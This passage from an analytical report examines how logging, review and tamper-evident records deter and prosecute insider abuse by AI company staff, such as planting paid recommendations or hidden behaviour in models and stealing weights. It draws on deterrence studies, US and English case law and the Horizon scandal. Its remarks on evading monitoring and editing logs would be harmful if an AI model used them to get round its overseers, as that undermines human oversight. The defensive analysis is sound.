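Certainty is the slightly stronger predictor overall, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Squaring the correlations shows that severity accounts for about 8% of the variation between employees and certainty for about 11%. For malicious acts, which are closest to Ruth's, severity is the stronger predictor. That result rests on only 10 studies of severity and 12 of certainty, and only one of all the studies dealt with clearly malicious behaviour. Certainty was also a better predictor in studies of following the rules (0.41) than in studies of breaking them (0.27).

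A second meta-analysis from the same year, which drew on 95 papers, estimated the effects of both detection and punishment at between 0.30 and 0.50. It describes these effects as medium, while the first describes its average effects as small to medium. The second also concludes that poor theoretical framing weakens much of the research, so the two differ more in their interpretation than in their estimates.

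Individual studies contradict each other. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022. Some found that detection discourages misuse but punishment does not, some found the reverse, and several found no effect of either. In two surveys by Herath and Rao, employees who expected harsher punishment were less inclined to follow the rules. Siponen and Vance found that the threat of sanctions had no significant effect once they accounted for the excuses employees use to justify violations to themselves.

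All but four of the 53 studies relied entirely on what people reported about themselves, usually their intentions in an imagined situation. Employees who fill in a questionnaire at work have good reason to claim that they would obey the rules, and they face no real temptation to break them, such as a $200,000 bribe.

In one of the better experiments of this kind, Vance and colleagues tested whether a login screen can make people feel accountable. They recruited 318 employees of a private university who used a system holding the records of about 1.5 million people. Each employee read a story about someone who looked up a record against the rules, then saw four versions of the login screen and rated how likely they would be to do the same. The screens combined four cues in different ways: the employee's own photograph and job title, a history of the employee's activity, signs that someone was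 auditing users, and the colleagues who were logged in.

All four cues increased the employees' sense of accountability. On a scale with a range of 18, the activity history raised it by 1.2 points, the audit notice by 1.1, the photograph by 0.8 and the colleagues by 0.3. Each additional point of accountability lowered the employees' stated intention to break the rules by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 10.

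Vance and colleagues call this a very large effect, but they base that on the widest possible change in accountability, 32 points. The four cues together raised accountability by about 3.4 points, which would lower the intention by only about 0.6. That is still worthwhile, because changing a login screen costs almost nothing. Only 27% of the employees approached completed the survey, and those who snoop may well have been less willing to answer.

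An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013), used written scenarios to test awareness of logging and awareness of audit separately. Both reduced the intention to break the rules. The distinction matters for an AI company because its administrators usually know that the system logs them but may doubt that anybody audits the log. A survey, *The impact of awareness of being monitored on computer usage policy compliance* (Raddatz, Marett and Trinkle, 2020), also suggests that penalties may work only to the extent that an organisation can detect misuse.

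### What employees did

The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from a large academic medical centre with a system that monitored who opened patients' electronic records (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*). Between January and July 2018, the system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission. The hospital later verified that all these cases were privacy breaches.

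The hospital chose 219 of these staff at random and emailed them on the night of the breach. It told them that it had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that such access violated privacy. The other 225 received no email. The researchers then counted how many in each group opened a record without a known work-related purpose again before the end of July.

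| | Warned (219 staff) | Not warned (225 staff) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further breaches | 4 | 326 |
| Further breaches involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The warning cut the share of repeat offenders by about 95%. Almost all the repeat breaches involved the same patient as the first, which suggests that people were following the illness of somebody they knew. Among people who were not warned, 17% of the repeat breaches came more than 90 days after the first.

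The monitoring system recorded both groups equally well, but only the warned staff had learned that somebody was reading the records. The unwarned staff show how little a record achieves when nobody acts on it, so they belong in the same cell of Ruth's table as the sealed log that no one reads.

The trial took place in only one hospital. The article calls it nonrandomised but describes random selection, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals. The description of the statistical test mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, a reference that evidently belongs to a different study. These weaknesses couldn't plausibly account for a gap between 2% and 40%, but they are a reason for a second trial.

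More importantly, the hospital took no disciplinary action until the trial was over, so the trial can't show how much a real punishment would have added. It also can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of information, since some staff may not have known that looking up a relative's record was forbidden until they read the email. Warned staff might have asked a colleague to look instead, which the trial would not have counted as a repeat offence. All 444 had already opened one record improperly, so the trial measures what stops a second offence, not whether an announcement beforehand would have stopped the first. Staff who snoop out of curiosity also have far less to gain than Ruth.

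The hospital is a close parallel, though, for an administrator who reads a former partner's conversations with a chatbot. An AI company could automatically message any employee who opens a conversation, naming the conversation and the stated reason, and ask for an explanation if the reason doesn't match a complaint. This is also fairer than dismissing an engineer over a doubtful flag, because an innocent engineer can answer the message in a minute.

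*Cleaning House* used theft and sales data from 392 restaurants, belonging to five firms, that adopted software to detect theft by staff. The firms introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at restaurants that had just adopted it with changes at the others. Theft fell and productivity improved. Stealing from the till is closer to Ruth's bribe than snooping is, because both are done for money, although the sums stolen are much smaller.

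Reminders can also change behaviour, at least for minor offences. *A longitudinal study to determine non-technical deterrence effects* used a company's web logs to measure the time employees spent on private browsing. A mild reminder that the internet was for business use reduced that time by 12%. About a year later, a sterner reminder warned employees that the company was monitoring them and would penalise violations, and the time fell by 33%. Some of the larger drop may have come from repeating the reminder.

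The effect of monitoring may wear off. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) reports that private browsing fell after an employer introduced internet monitoring, because employees worried about punishment and their privacy, but that the effect had gone four months later. Perhaps the employees had noticed that nobody was punished. In a field study by Hensel and Kacprzak, included in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an employer punished people who broke its internet rules. This also influenced their unpunished colleagues, and the effect lasted until the data ended three months later. That study had no control group, so something else may explain the effect.

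The field studies support the model's emphasis on response. A company that wants its log to deter people for years has to keep showing them that somebody reads it, for instance by asking about a few entries every week, including harmless ones.

### Does sealing the log add anything?

None of the 53 studies in the summary compares a tamper-evident log with an ordinary one, and neither do the hospital, restaurant or browsing studies, so the rise from 10% to 40% in Ruth's example is an assumption. The evidence supports the part of the argument that depends on review, but the part that depends on sealing the log rests on reasoning.

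Testing directly whether sealed logs deter serious abuse would be nearly impossible. If one administrator in 1,000 committed a serious abuse each year and sealing the log halved that rate, an experiment would need about 47,000 administrators in each of two groups for a year. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The hospital trial was possible only because 444 people at one institution broke the same rule in seven months.

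Researchers could test intentions much more cheaply by showing a few hundred administrators two versions of a notice. One would state that the company logs their actions, and the other would add that an outside auditor holds a fingerprint of the log that nobody in the company can change. What administrators say they would do may not match what they do, but the experiment would at least show whether they notice the difference.

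Tamper-evident records might deter administrators more than they deter other employees. D'Arcy and Hovav found in a survey that monitoring and security training had less influence on people who were good with computers. These people may feel confident that they can get around monitoring, and an administrator who runs the log has the most reason to feel that way. Sealing the log removes the easiest way around monitoring, which is to edit the log undetected, and administrators are the employees most likely to understand this. Sealing makes no difference to the chance of catching a clerk who could never have edited the log.

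The same survey found that monitoring had less influence on people who worked more days away from the office. Administrators of AI systems can often do their jobs entirely from home, so results from hospital wards and restaurants may not fully apply to them.

### Whom does a record fail to deter?

Even a sealed log with a careful reviewer does not deter some people, because the terms in their calculation differ from Ruth's. The gain stays at $200,000 for each person in the table.

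| Insider | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment after detection | Cost of punishment | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth, who wants to keep her career | 40% | 50% | $2 million | $400,000 |
| A foreign agent who will be abroad by then | 40% | 5% | $2 million | $40,000 |
| An engineer who has already decided to leave | 40% | 50% | $800,000 | $160,000 |
| An engineer who thinks she has found a way around the log | 5%, as she sees it | 50% | $2 million | $50,000 |

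The foreign agent would go ahead even if detection were certain, because the expected cost would still be only $100,000. Detection helps the company repair the damage, but it does little to deter an insider whose success puts them beyond punishment.

The engineer who is leaving no longer cares about dismissal, which accounts for $1.2 million of Ruth's $2 million in this example. Linwei Ding already had his own company while he worked at Google, so he had less to lose from being fired than a colleague who planned to stay. A company can partly make up for this by announcing that it examines the past year's logs for everyone who resigns. If that raised the chance of detection to 60%, the expected cost would be $240,000, and the theft would no longer pay.

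If the engineer is wrong to believe she can get around the log, the company has a good chance of catching her, but it has still failed to deter her. It could reduce such mistakes by explaining how the log works and who holds the copies of its fingerprint, without revealing which patterns trigger an alert.

The table doesn't cover people who act on conviction, because what they hope to achieve can't be expressed as a sum of money. Edward Snowden publicly identified himself as the source of the NSA disclosures, so by then the fear of being found out can hardly have restrained him. Such people may be willing to accept punishment, or may even see it as proof of their sincerity. Some are whistle-blowers whom the public would not want the company to deter.

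Anger can also outweigh the fear of punishment. In a survey that Lowry and colleagues published in 2015, the severity, certainty and speed of punishment had no significant influence on reactive computer abuse, the kind that employees commit in retaliation. ByteDance's account of its former intern, if true, fits this pattern. Settling his complaint about resources might have done more to prevent the damage than keeping a better log.

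People in the last group don't think they are doing anything wrong. An engineer who skips the review at night to repair a broken chatbot may feel entitled to, and an administrator who reads one conversation may reason that nobody will be hurt. Siponen and Vance studied excuses of this kind. These people are probably the easiest to reach, because being reminded of the rule and having to give a reason takes away their excuse. That may be part of why the hospital's email worked so well.

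### The cost to morale

Monitoring affects everyone it covers, most of whom would never have offended. In the internet-monitoring study, employees became less willing to help beyond their formal duties. After four months, this loss of goodwill towards the organisation persisted, but the reduction in private browsing had disappeared.

A scenario experiment by Khansa and colleagues found that internet monitoring reduced private browsing but also reduced employees' loyalty. Posey and colleagues reported that monitoring increased internal computer abuse, but their survey took place at a single point in time, and companies that already suffer from abuse may monitor more because of it. Vance and colleagues warn that heavy-handed deterrence can lower morale or provoke employees into doing the opposite of what the policy requires.

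Monitoring doesn't always do this harm, since productivity rose in the restaurants that installed theft-monitoring software. The effect seems to depend largely on what the employer watches. Most of the evidence of harm comes from employers who tracked private browsing, which many employees regard as minor and partly their own business. A log of changes to a live system prompt records only work, and software engineers already expect colleagues to see who changed which line of code. Administrators may therefore resent it less than tracking of their browsing, though none of these studies tested that.

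Kuo and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor staff no more than the regulations require. An AI company has fewer regulations to follow, but it can show the same restraint by limiting its closest scrutiny to the acts that matter. If 40 of its 5,000 staff can copy the model's weights, it needs to review how those 40 use that access. Also tracking which websites the other 4,960 visit would add very little, and the resentment could make them less willing to report something odd.

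## Can the record support a prosecution?

When Ruth weighed the bribe, she put her chance of being punished, if caught, at 50%. The company can dismiss her as soon as a manager is convinced she did it. To convict her, prosecutors must persuade a court to admit the log, persuade a jury to believe it, and show that the edit was a crime even though editing the prompt was her job. In the United States, showing that the edit was a crime can be harder than proving that it happened.

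### Misusing access that you have

The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. For decades, courts disagreed about whether an insider with valid permission but a bad purpose exceeded authorised access. The U.S. Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

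Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked an acquaintance for a loan. The acquaintance reported him, and the FBI had the acquaintance offer Van Buren about $5,000 to search the state's licence plate database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own credentials. His department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes, so he knew he was breaking its rules. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

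The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Under the CFAA, a person exceeds authorised access by using it to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The case depended largely on the meaning of "so". The government took it to cover the circumstances of the access, so an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting but commit a crime by opening it to help with a job application to a competitor. The majority took "so" to refer only to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that the person may access. On that reading, opening a permitted folder for a bad reason is not a CFAA offence, but opening one that is closed to the person is. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

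The history of the law supports the majority. The original 1984 version expressly covered people who used their access for purposes beyond their authorisation, and Congress removed the reference to purpose two years later. The majority also pointed out that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email from a work computer. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, compared the case to trespass. A person allowed onto land for one purpose trespasses by entering for another. Many people would probably judge Van Buren that way, but the dissent's reading makes it hard to explain why Congress deleted the words that would have covered him.

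Insider abuse is defined by its unapproved purpose, so much of it falls outside this clause. Ruth's permission to edit the prompt covers the Sunday edit. It would not cover the edit if she had moved to another team, the company had removed her prompt role, and she had found a way back in. Removing permissions that people no longer need therefore also makes some later abuse a crime.

Since then, at least one federal appeals court has read the CFAA even more narrowly. In August 2025 the Third Circuit decided a dispute between NRA Group, a debt collection firm, and two former employees. One had asked the other to get into her work computer, against company policy, and they had shared a spreadsheet of passwords. The court held that employees with legitimate access do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace policies unless there is "evidence of code-based hacking", according to the law firm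 Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025). The court replaced its opinion in October without changing the outcome (*NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau*, 2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*, 2026). In the states that the Third Circuit covers, a colleague who borrows Ruth's password with her consent may therefore have broken only the company's rules.

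### Damaging a system that you run

The CFAA's separate clause on damage covers more of what an administrator can ordinarily do. It punishes anyone who intentionally causes damage to a computer "without authorization", and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a Texas company that hosted web pages, and could change any setting on its network. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend sabotaging it. He deleted 625 files of backup history, stopped future backups, forwarded executives' emails to his own account, and put false contact details into the alert system so nobody would receive its warnings. He also changed a setting so employees would lose remote access the next time someone rebooted the system. Then he left a resignation letter. The repairs cost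 the company more than $130,000.

In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017), Thomas argued that he had authority to cause damage because his job included deleting files and taking systems offline. The Fifth Circuit accepted that routine maintenance might count as damage and that the company had authorised it, but rejected his claim that permission for some damaging acts covers all of them. It held that the clause applies when the person had no permission for "that particular act of damage". The court upheld his conviction, for which the trial court had sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervised release and $131,391 in restitution.

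Other courts have given harsher sentences for the same offence. According to the Justice Department, a federal judge sentenced the software developer Davis Lu to four years in prison in August 2025 for planting destructive code on his employer's network.

Van Buren leaves the Thomas ruling largely untouched, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the access clause and Thomas concerned a different one. The table below applies both decisions to abuses by AI company staff who hold the relevant permissions. Its entries are inferences, not rulings.

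| Act | Access clause | Damage clause | Other possible charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a paid recommendation to the prompt | No | Arguable | Fraud, because of the secret payment |
| Planting a hidden behaviour during training | No | Likely | Depends on how it is used |
| Copying model weights | No | No, the original is intact | Theft of trade secrets |
| Reading a former partner's conversations | No | No | Few at federal level |
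| Using a helpful-only model for a private project | No | No | Depends on what the person does with the answers |
| Deleting log entries | No | Likely | Obstruction, if meant to impede a federal investigation |

The first row is the most doubtful. Ruth's lawyer would say that the chatbot worked perfectly and only recommended a firm. It helps her that the Supreme Court described damage under the CFAA as technological harm, such as the corruption of files. Prosecutors could reply with an earlier New York decision, which the Fifth Circuit cited in *Thomas*, under which a system is damaged if it no longer works as it did and has "an unwanted characteristic". A prompt that secretly promotes an investment firm fits that description well, but the Fifth Circuit did not decide how much harm the clause requires.

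Thomas's conduct also made it easy to prove that he had no permission. The judges wrote that no reasonable employee could have thought otherwise, and pointed out that he had disabled the alerts, resigned straight afterwards and fled to Brazil. He had also told his friend that he might have broken the law, and named the CFAA. Ruth's edit looks like her daily work, so proof that she had no permission would have to come from the log. The most damaging entry might be the false reason she typed, since an engineer who believed she had permission would have no need to call an investment tip a spelling correction.

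### What a signed limit changes

A company might ask its administrators to sign a statement of what they may do, but how much this helps depends on the wording. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether the gates in its test are only technical barriers or can also be limits in contracts and policies. The Justice Department's charging policy, *9-48.000*, updated in May 2022, settles part of that question for federal prosecutors.

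| What the company puts in writing | Effect on a charge of exceeding authorised access |
| --- | --- |
| "You may edit the prompt only for approved purposes" | None, because the limit concerns purpose |
| "Your access ends automatically if you misuse it" | None, because prosecutors do not accept automatic withdrawal |
| "You may never open the weights folder" | Possibly enough, because the ban is total |
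| "We have withdrawn your access as of today" | Strong, if the person received and understood it |

The third row is uncertain because the policy requires that code or configuration divide the computer into permitted and forbidden areas, but makes a narrow exception for written bans that apply in all circumstances. A company that wants to rely on such a ban should also lock the folder. The lock does not have to be unbreakable, since the policy treats even an unsuccessful barrier as evidence that the person knew the area was closed. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and a later administration could rewrite it.

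Purpose limits are more useful under the damage clause. ClickMotive had no specific rule on deleting backups, and prosecutors did not offer its employee handbook at the trial, yet the jury convicted Thomas. For an ambiguous act like Ruth's, a signed rule that no prompt goes live without a colleague's approval would show that she lacked permission for that edit. It would also defeat the excuse that she broke no rule, which she could make at a company that had never decided who may change the prompt.

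### Other charges, and an English comparison

Theft of trade secrets is the natural charge for copying weights, and it is the one on which Linwei Ding's conviction still stands. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a company that gave all 5,000 staff access to the weights would weaken its case. In the NRA Group case, the Third Circuit held that passwords were not trade secrets because they had no independent economic value (IPWatchdog, *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees*, 2025).

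Federal wire fraud law covers schemes to deprive people of money or property by deceit, and since a 2010 Supreme Court decision its "honest services" branch has covered bribes and kickbacks. Ruth's $200,000 is a bribe, so this may be the most promising charge against her. But it requires proof of the payment, which the company's log cannot provide. A jury also convicted Van Buren of honest-services fraud, but the appeals court vacated that conviction too, on grounds specific to bribery of public officials.

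The company can also sue for breach of contract. It needs to show that its account is more likely true than not, but it must put a figure on its loss. ByteDance chose a civil suit against its former intern. The Congressional Research Service notes that some misuse of data by insiders may not violate any federal criminal law, and suggests that Congress might consider filling the gap. An administrator who reads a former partner's conversations and tells nobody probably falls into that gap.

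English law would treat the same administrator differently. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this to an American Express credit analyst in Florida. Her employer had authorised her to open only the accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on details that an accomplice used to forge cards. The judges held that her access was unauthorised even though her computer let her open any customer's account. English courts have been less clear about someone who opens an assigned account for a bad reason. For that case, section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible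 for it.

### Getting the log into evidence

If prosecutors charge Ruth, the judge decides whether the jury may see the log (admissibility), and the jury then decides how far to believe it (weight). The Federal Rules of Evidence govern admissibility in US federal courts, and three of them matter most here.

Rule 902(13) concerns authenticity, meaning whether the record is what the prosecution claims it is. Since December 2017, a party has been able to authenticate a record generated by an electronic system with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. The certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result. The party must give the other side notice before the trial and a chance to inspect the record. At Ruth's company, the certificate should come from someone who understands the logging software and did not administer it alongside her.

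Rule 902(14) covers copies. An investigator copies the log, computes the hash values of the original and the copy, and certifies that they match. The official note to the rule names hash values as the usual method. India's 2023 evidence law, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, similarly includes a certificate form for electronic records with a space for the hash value. Saxena (2026), in *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence*, argues that the law does much more than rename old colonial statutes.

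The fingerprint in Rule 902(14) covers a different period from the fingerprints in a hash chain. If investigators copy the log on Wednesday, matching fingerprints show that the jury is looking at Wednesday's log, but not what happened to it between Ruth's edit on Sunday and the copying. A chain with an outside anchor at ten past two on Sunday morning covers those three days. The prosecution needs other evidence for the ten minutes before the anchor.

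Hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true, is normally inadmissible, but Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at about the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of regular activity, and making such records must have been a regular practice. Even then, the judge can exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or method of preparation is untrustworthy.

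Much of Ruth's log may not be hearsay, because US courts have generally treated hearsay as something a person asserts, and software wrote the time and the account name. Prosecutors may use her typed reason against her because it is her own statement. The colleague's approval is the sort of entry that needs the business records exception. A log the company keeps every day easily qualifies for that exception, but a report it compiles after it suspects her does not, because the Supreme Court held in 1943 that a railway's accident report, written with litigation in mind, was not made in the regular course of business. In a criminal trial, an auditor who analysed the log for the prosecution will usually have to testify and face cross-examination.

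None of these rules requires a tamper-evident log. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud conviction of a bank's computer programmer and ruled that the mere possibility that someone had altered computer records affected their weight but not their admissibility. An ordinary log will therefore usually reach the jury. Sealing helps once it does, when Ruth's lawyer asks the witness who could have edited the entry. Without a seal, the witness would have to list six colleagues.

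A lawyer can also attack a sealed log over its format. An entry's fingerprint changes if an export program reorders its fields or writes the date differently. Brömme therefore recommends converting every record to one fixed form before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, a harmless export could make a genuine log look forged to a jury. Brömme also distinguishes the time recorded in an entry from the time its anchor proves. An anchor shows only that the record existed by a certain time, so the prosecution should not present that as the exact time of the edit.

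### The EU's presumption for ledgers

European Union law goes further than the American rules by giving some sealed records more weight as evidence. The regulation on electronic identification, as amended in 2024, defines an electronic ledger as a sequence of electronic records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their order. Under Article 45k, a court may not refuse a ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". Courts must also presume that the records in a qualified ledger are in the correct order and unaltered, and anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence.

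Article 45l requires one or more qualified trust service providers to create and manage the ledger. These are companies that national authorities supervise and that undergo regular audits. The ledger must establish where each record came from, keep the records in a unique order, and make any later change immediately detectable. A log that Ruth's employer runs for itself does not qualify, however well it is built. A company that doesn't want to move its log could buy qualified time stamps for the log's fingerprint, since the regulation has a similar presumption for the time on the stamp and the integrity of the data it covers.

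The presumption covers the record's order and integrity, not its truth, so it would not apply to Ruth's description of her edit as a spelling correction. English law has a broader presumption, which contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

### Horizon

Britain's Post Office relies on subpostmasters, who run local branches and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, treated these shortfalls as theft or false accounting.

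Before Horizon, about six subpostmasters or staff a year were convicted, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. The rate then rose by 766%, to about 52 a year. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports over 700 convictions. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900, probably because that figure includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

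Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly and that nobody had misused it before a court could admit its output. When the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, consulted on the rule in 1995, the Post Office's lawyers called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and said they wanted arguments about computer evidence to concern its weight, not its admissibility. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

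A subpostmaster could in principle rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. An accused person who saw only their own branch's accounts had little basis for contesting the computer's total. The distinction between admissibility and weight protects defendants only if they can examine the system that produced the record.

Subpostmasters eventually sued together, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. Those staff were administrators in the sense used here, but the law held the subpostmaster responsible for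 accounts that those staff could change. Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk in 2024. The police investigation was still under way in June 2026.

The presumption remained in force after the scandal. The government ran a call for evidence on it from January to April 2025. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice acknowledged that the presumption had proved flawed, but warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked correctly could slow down trials, many of which depend on thousands of digital documents. It asked whether a new rule should treat text messages differently from software-generated evidence such as an accounting total. An administrator's log would probably fall in the second group. Computer Weekly's guide, still current in December 2025, reported that the rules on evidence had not changed.

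A hash chain alone would not have prevented the Horizon injustice, because it would have preserved false totals just as it preserves true ones. It could have helped with the remote changes if every alteration to an account by Fujitsu's staff had left an entry under the employee's own name, and if accused subpostmasters had been entitled to see those entries. The ministry blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. An outside copy of the log would make such deception riskier, because the party would no longer control the only version.

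### Protecting the falsely accused

A tamper-evident record can clear an administrator as well as convict one. PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, provides this protection for computers in a network whose members do not trust one another. It works as follows:

1. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. With every message, it signs the log's latest fingerprint, so other computers hold evidence of what its log contained.
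2. Other computers act as its witnesses. They fetch the log and feed the recorded inputs to a correct copy of the same software.
3. If the copy's outputs differ from the recorded ones, the witnesses have proof of misbehaviour that anyone can check. If the computer merely fails to respond, they suspect it until it does.

PeerReview guarantees that nobody can construct a valid proof of misbehavior against a computer that follows the rules, and that such a computer can clear itself of suspicion by answering every challenge. The guarantee assumes that the software always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, that messages eventually arrive, and that nobody can forge a signature.

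People don't behave like such software, so a witness cannot check what Ruth did on Sunday by rerunning it. But the defence by challenge still applies. Suppose a company gave administrators a signed receipt for every act and let them keep the receipts outside its systems. If a manager later accused Ruth of an edit, she could demand the entry with her signature and proof that it was in a log witnesses had signed at the time. If the manager could produce only an unsigned line in a database, her lawyer would have a simple argument that no subpostmaster had. But her receipts could not show that she did nothing else that night, for the same reasons that any log's completeness is doubtful.

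Audita, the system for tracing accidents, protects the innocent in a similar way. Du and Chen prove that if all of a person's own messages pass the checks, an attacker who forges other entries or deletes sealed ones cannot raise the minimum responsibility assigned to that person. Audita reports its findings under the four headings of negligence law: whether the person had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. It can therefore find that an engineer skipped a required review but that the accident would have happened anyway. Du and Chen intend these findings to inform a court's judgment, not replace it.

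Neither system protects an innocent person whose key has been stolen. PeerReview, for example, treats a computer as faulty if an attacker controls its key. For a person, the consequences could be worse than with an ordinary log, because jurors who have heard an expert explain that nobody could have forged the record may overlook the possibility that somebody else signed it, much as English courts trusted Horizon's totals. Ruth's defence would then depend on the company's records of her hardware key. If the company keeps those records only in a system administered by a colleague who is also a suspect, she may be no better able to defend herself than the subpostmasters were.

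## Which acts must be blocked, and for which is a record enough?

Even if a sealed log helps to convict Ruth, the users who followed the chatbot's investment tip don't get their money back. The company could prevent such harm by requiring a colleague to approve everything an administrator does, but its staff would spend much of the day waiting for approval. So it has to decide for each act whether to block it or only record it.

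A common rule in computer security makes the choice depend on detection and recovery. If the company would discover an act in time and could repair the damage, holding someone to account afterwards may be enough. If the act could cause an immediate catastrophe, the company should prevent it. The research on deterrence suggests adding punishment to the rule, because a record discourages only people who expect to suffer for what it shows. A record is then enough if three conditions hold:

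1. Somebody will notice the act before it has done much harm.
2. The company can undo most of the harm.
3. The person will still be within reach of punishment.

The conditions partly make up for one another. A company that restores a vandalised file within a minute loses little, even if it never catches the vandal. If it can't repair the damage, a record helps mainly by discouraging the act, so the prospect of punishment matters much more. If a foreign agent copies model weights, the company can neither undo the theft nor punish the agent, and detecting the copying only as it finishes changes little.

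Most acts only partly meet the conditions, so the company also has to compare its likely losses with the cost of blocking. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

### Reading conversations

A company's support staff open 30,000 conversations a year to deal with complaints. Four times a year, a staff member reads a conversation out of curiosity or spite, and each incident costs the company $50,000 in investigation, compensation and lost customers.

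If the company records every opening and a reviewer asks about the unusual ones, one incident a year remains, and the review costs $20,000. If a colleague must approve every opening beforehand, nobody snoops, but each approval delays the work by ten minutes, which costs $10.

| | Loss from snooping | Cost of the control | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
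| Record and review | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Approve every opening | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Administrators open conversations for legitimate reasons far more often than to snoop, so requiring approval each time would be a greater burden than the snooping it prevents. Recording each opening is the better choice, even though it fails the condition that the harm can be repaired, since nobody can make a snooper forget the conversation.

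If the log deterred nobody, recording would still cost less than approval ($220,000 against $300,000), but the company would be better off with no control. The log pays for itself if it prevents two incidents every five years.

Other assumptions could reverse the result. Approval becomes the cheaper control if an incident costs more than $280,000, if an approval costs less than about $2.33, or if the company would have more than about 22 incidents a year without either control and the log still stops three quarters of them.

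Software can bring the cost down that far by approving any opening that matches a current complaint. If one opening in 20 lacks a match, a colleague reviews 1,500 a year, at a cost of $15,000. If this also stops the last incident, the total falls to $35,000, half the cost of recording alone. A determined snooper could still invent a complaint, but it is much easier to prove that a complaint is false than to prove a bad motive.

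The harm could also plausibly reach the $280,000 threshold, because the $50,000 is the company's average cost and the victim may lose far more. If an employee uses a conversation to find out where a former partner now lives, the consequences could be violent. A company could require approval before employees read the conversations of users who have reported threats, and only record access to the rest.

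### Copying model weights

If there is a 1% chance each year that an insider steals the weights, and a theft would cause $10 billion in losses, including harm to people outside the company, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A sealed log that deters half the thefts would cut that to $50 million at negligible cost. If two-person approval, locked rooms and slow network links cost $10 million a year and block 95% of thefts, the remaining expected loss is $5 million, for a total of $15 million a year.

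Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | In the example | Recording becomes cheaper if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of thefts that blocking stops | 95% | below 60% |
| Share of thefts that the log deters | 50% | above 85% |
| Yearly cost of blocking | $10 million | above $45 million |
| Yearly chance of a theft | 1% | below about 0.22% |
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | below about $2.2 billion |

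Nobody knows the chance of a theft, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of four. The 50% figure for deterrence probably overstates the log's effect, because a foreign intelligence service is among the most likely thieves and its agents expect to be out of reach of punishment.

The 95% figure is easier to doubt. Five years after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA had still not properly implemented two-person control of its equipment rooms. If a company blocks copying at only half of its data centres, a thief will choose one of the others, and the true figure may be well below 60%. The company would then have paid $10 million for less protection than it assumed. It should keep the log either way, since deterring half the thefts that blocking misses saves another $2.5 million a year.

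A smaller developer could reasonably choose differently. If the theft of its model would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million. Recording cuts that to $2.5 million, while blocking costs $10.25 million in total.

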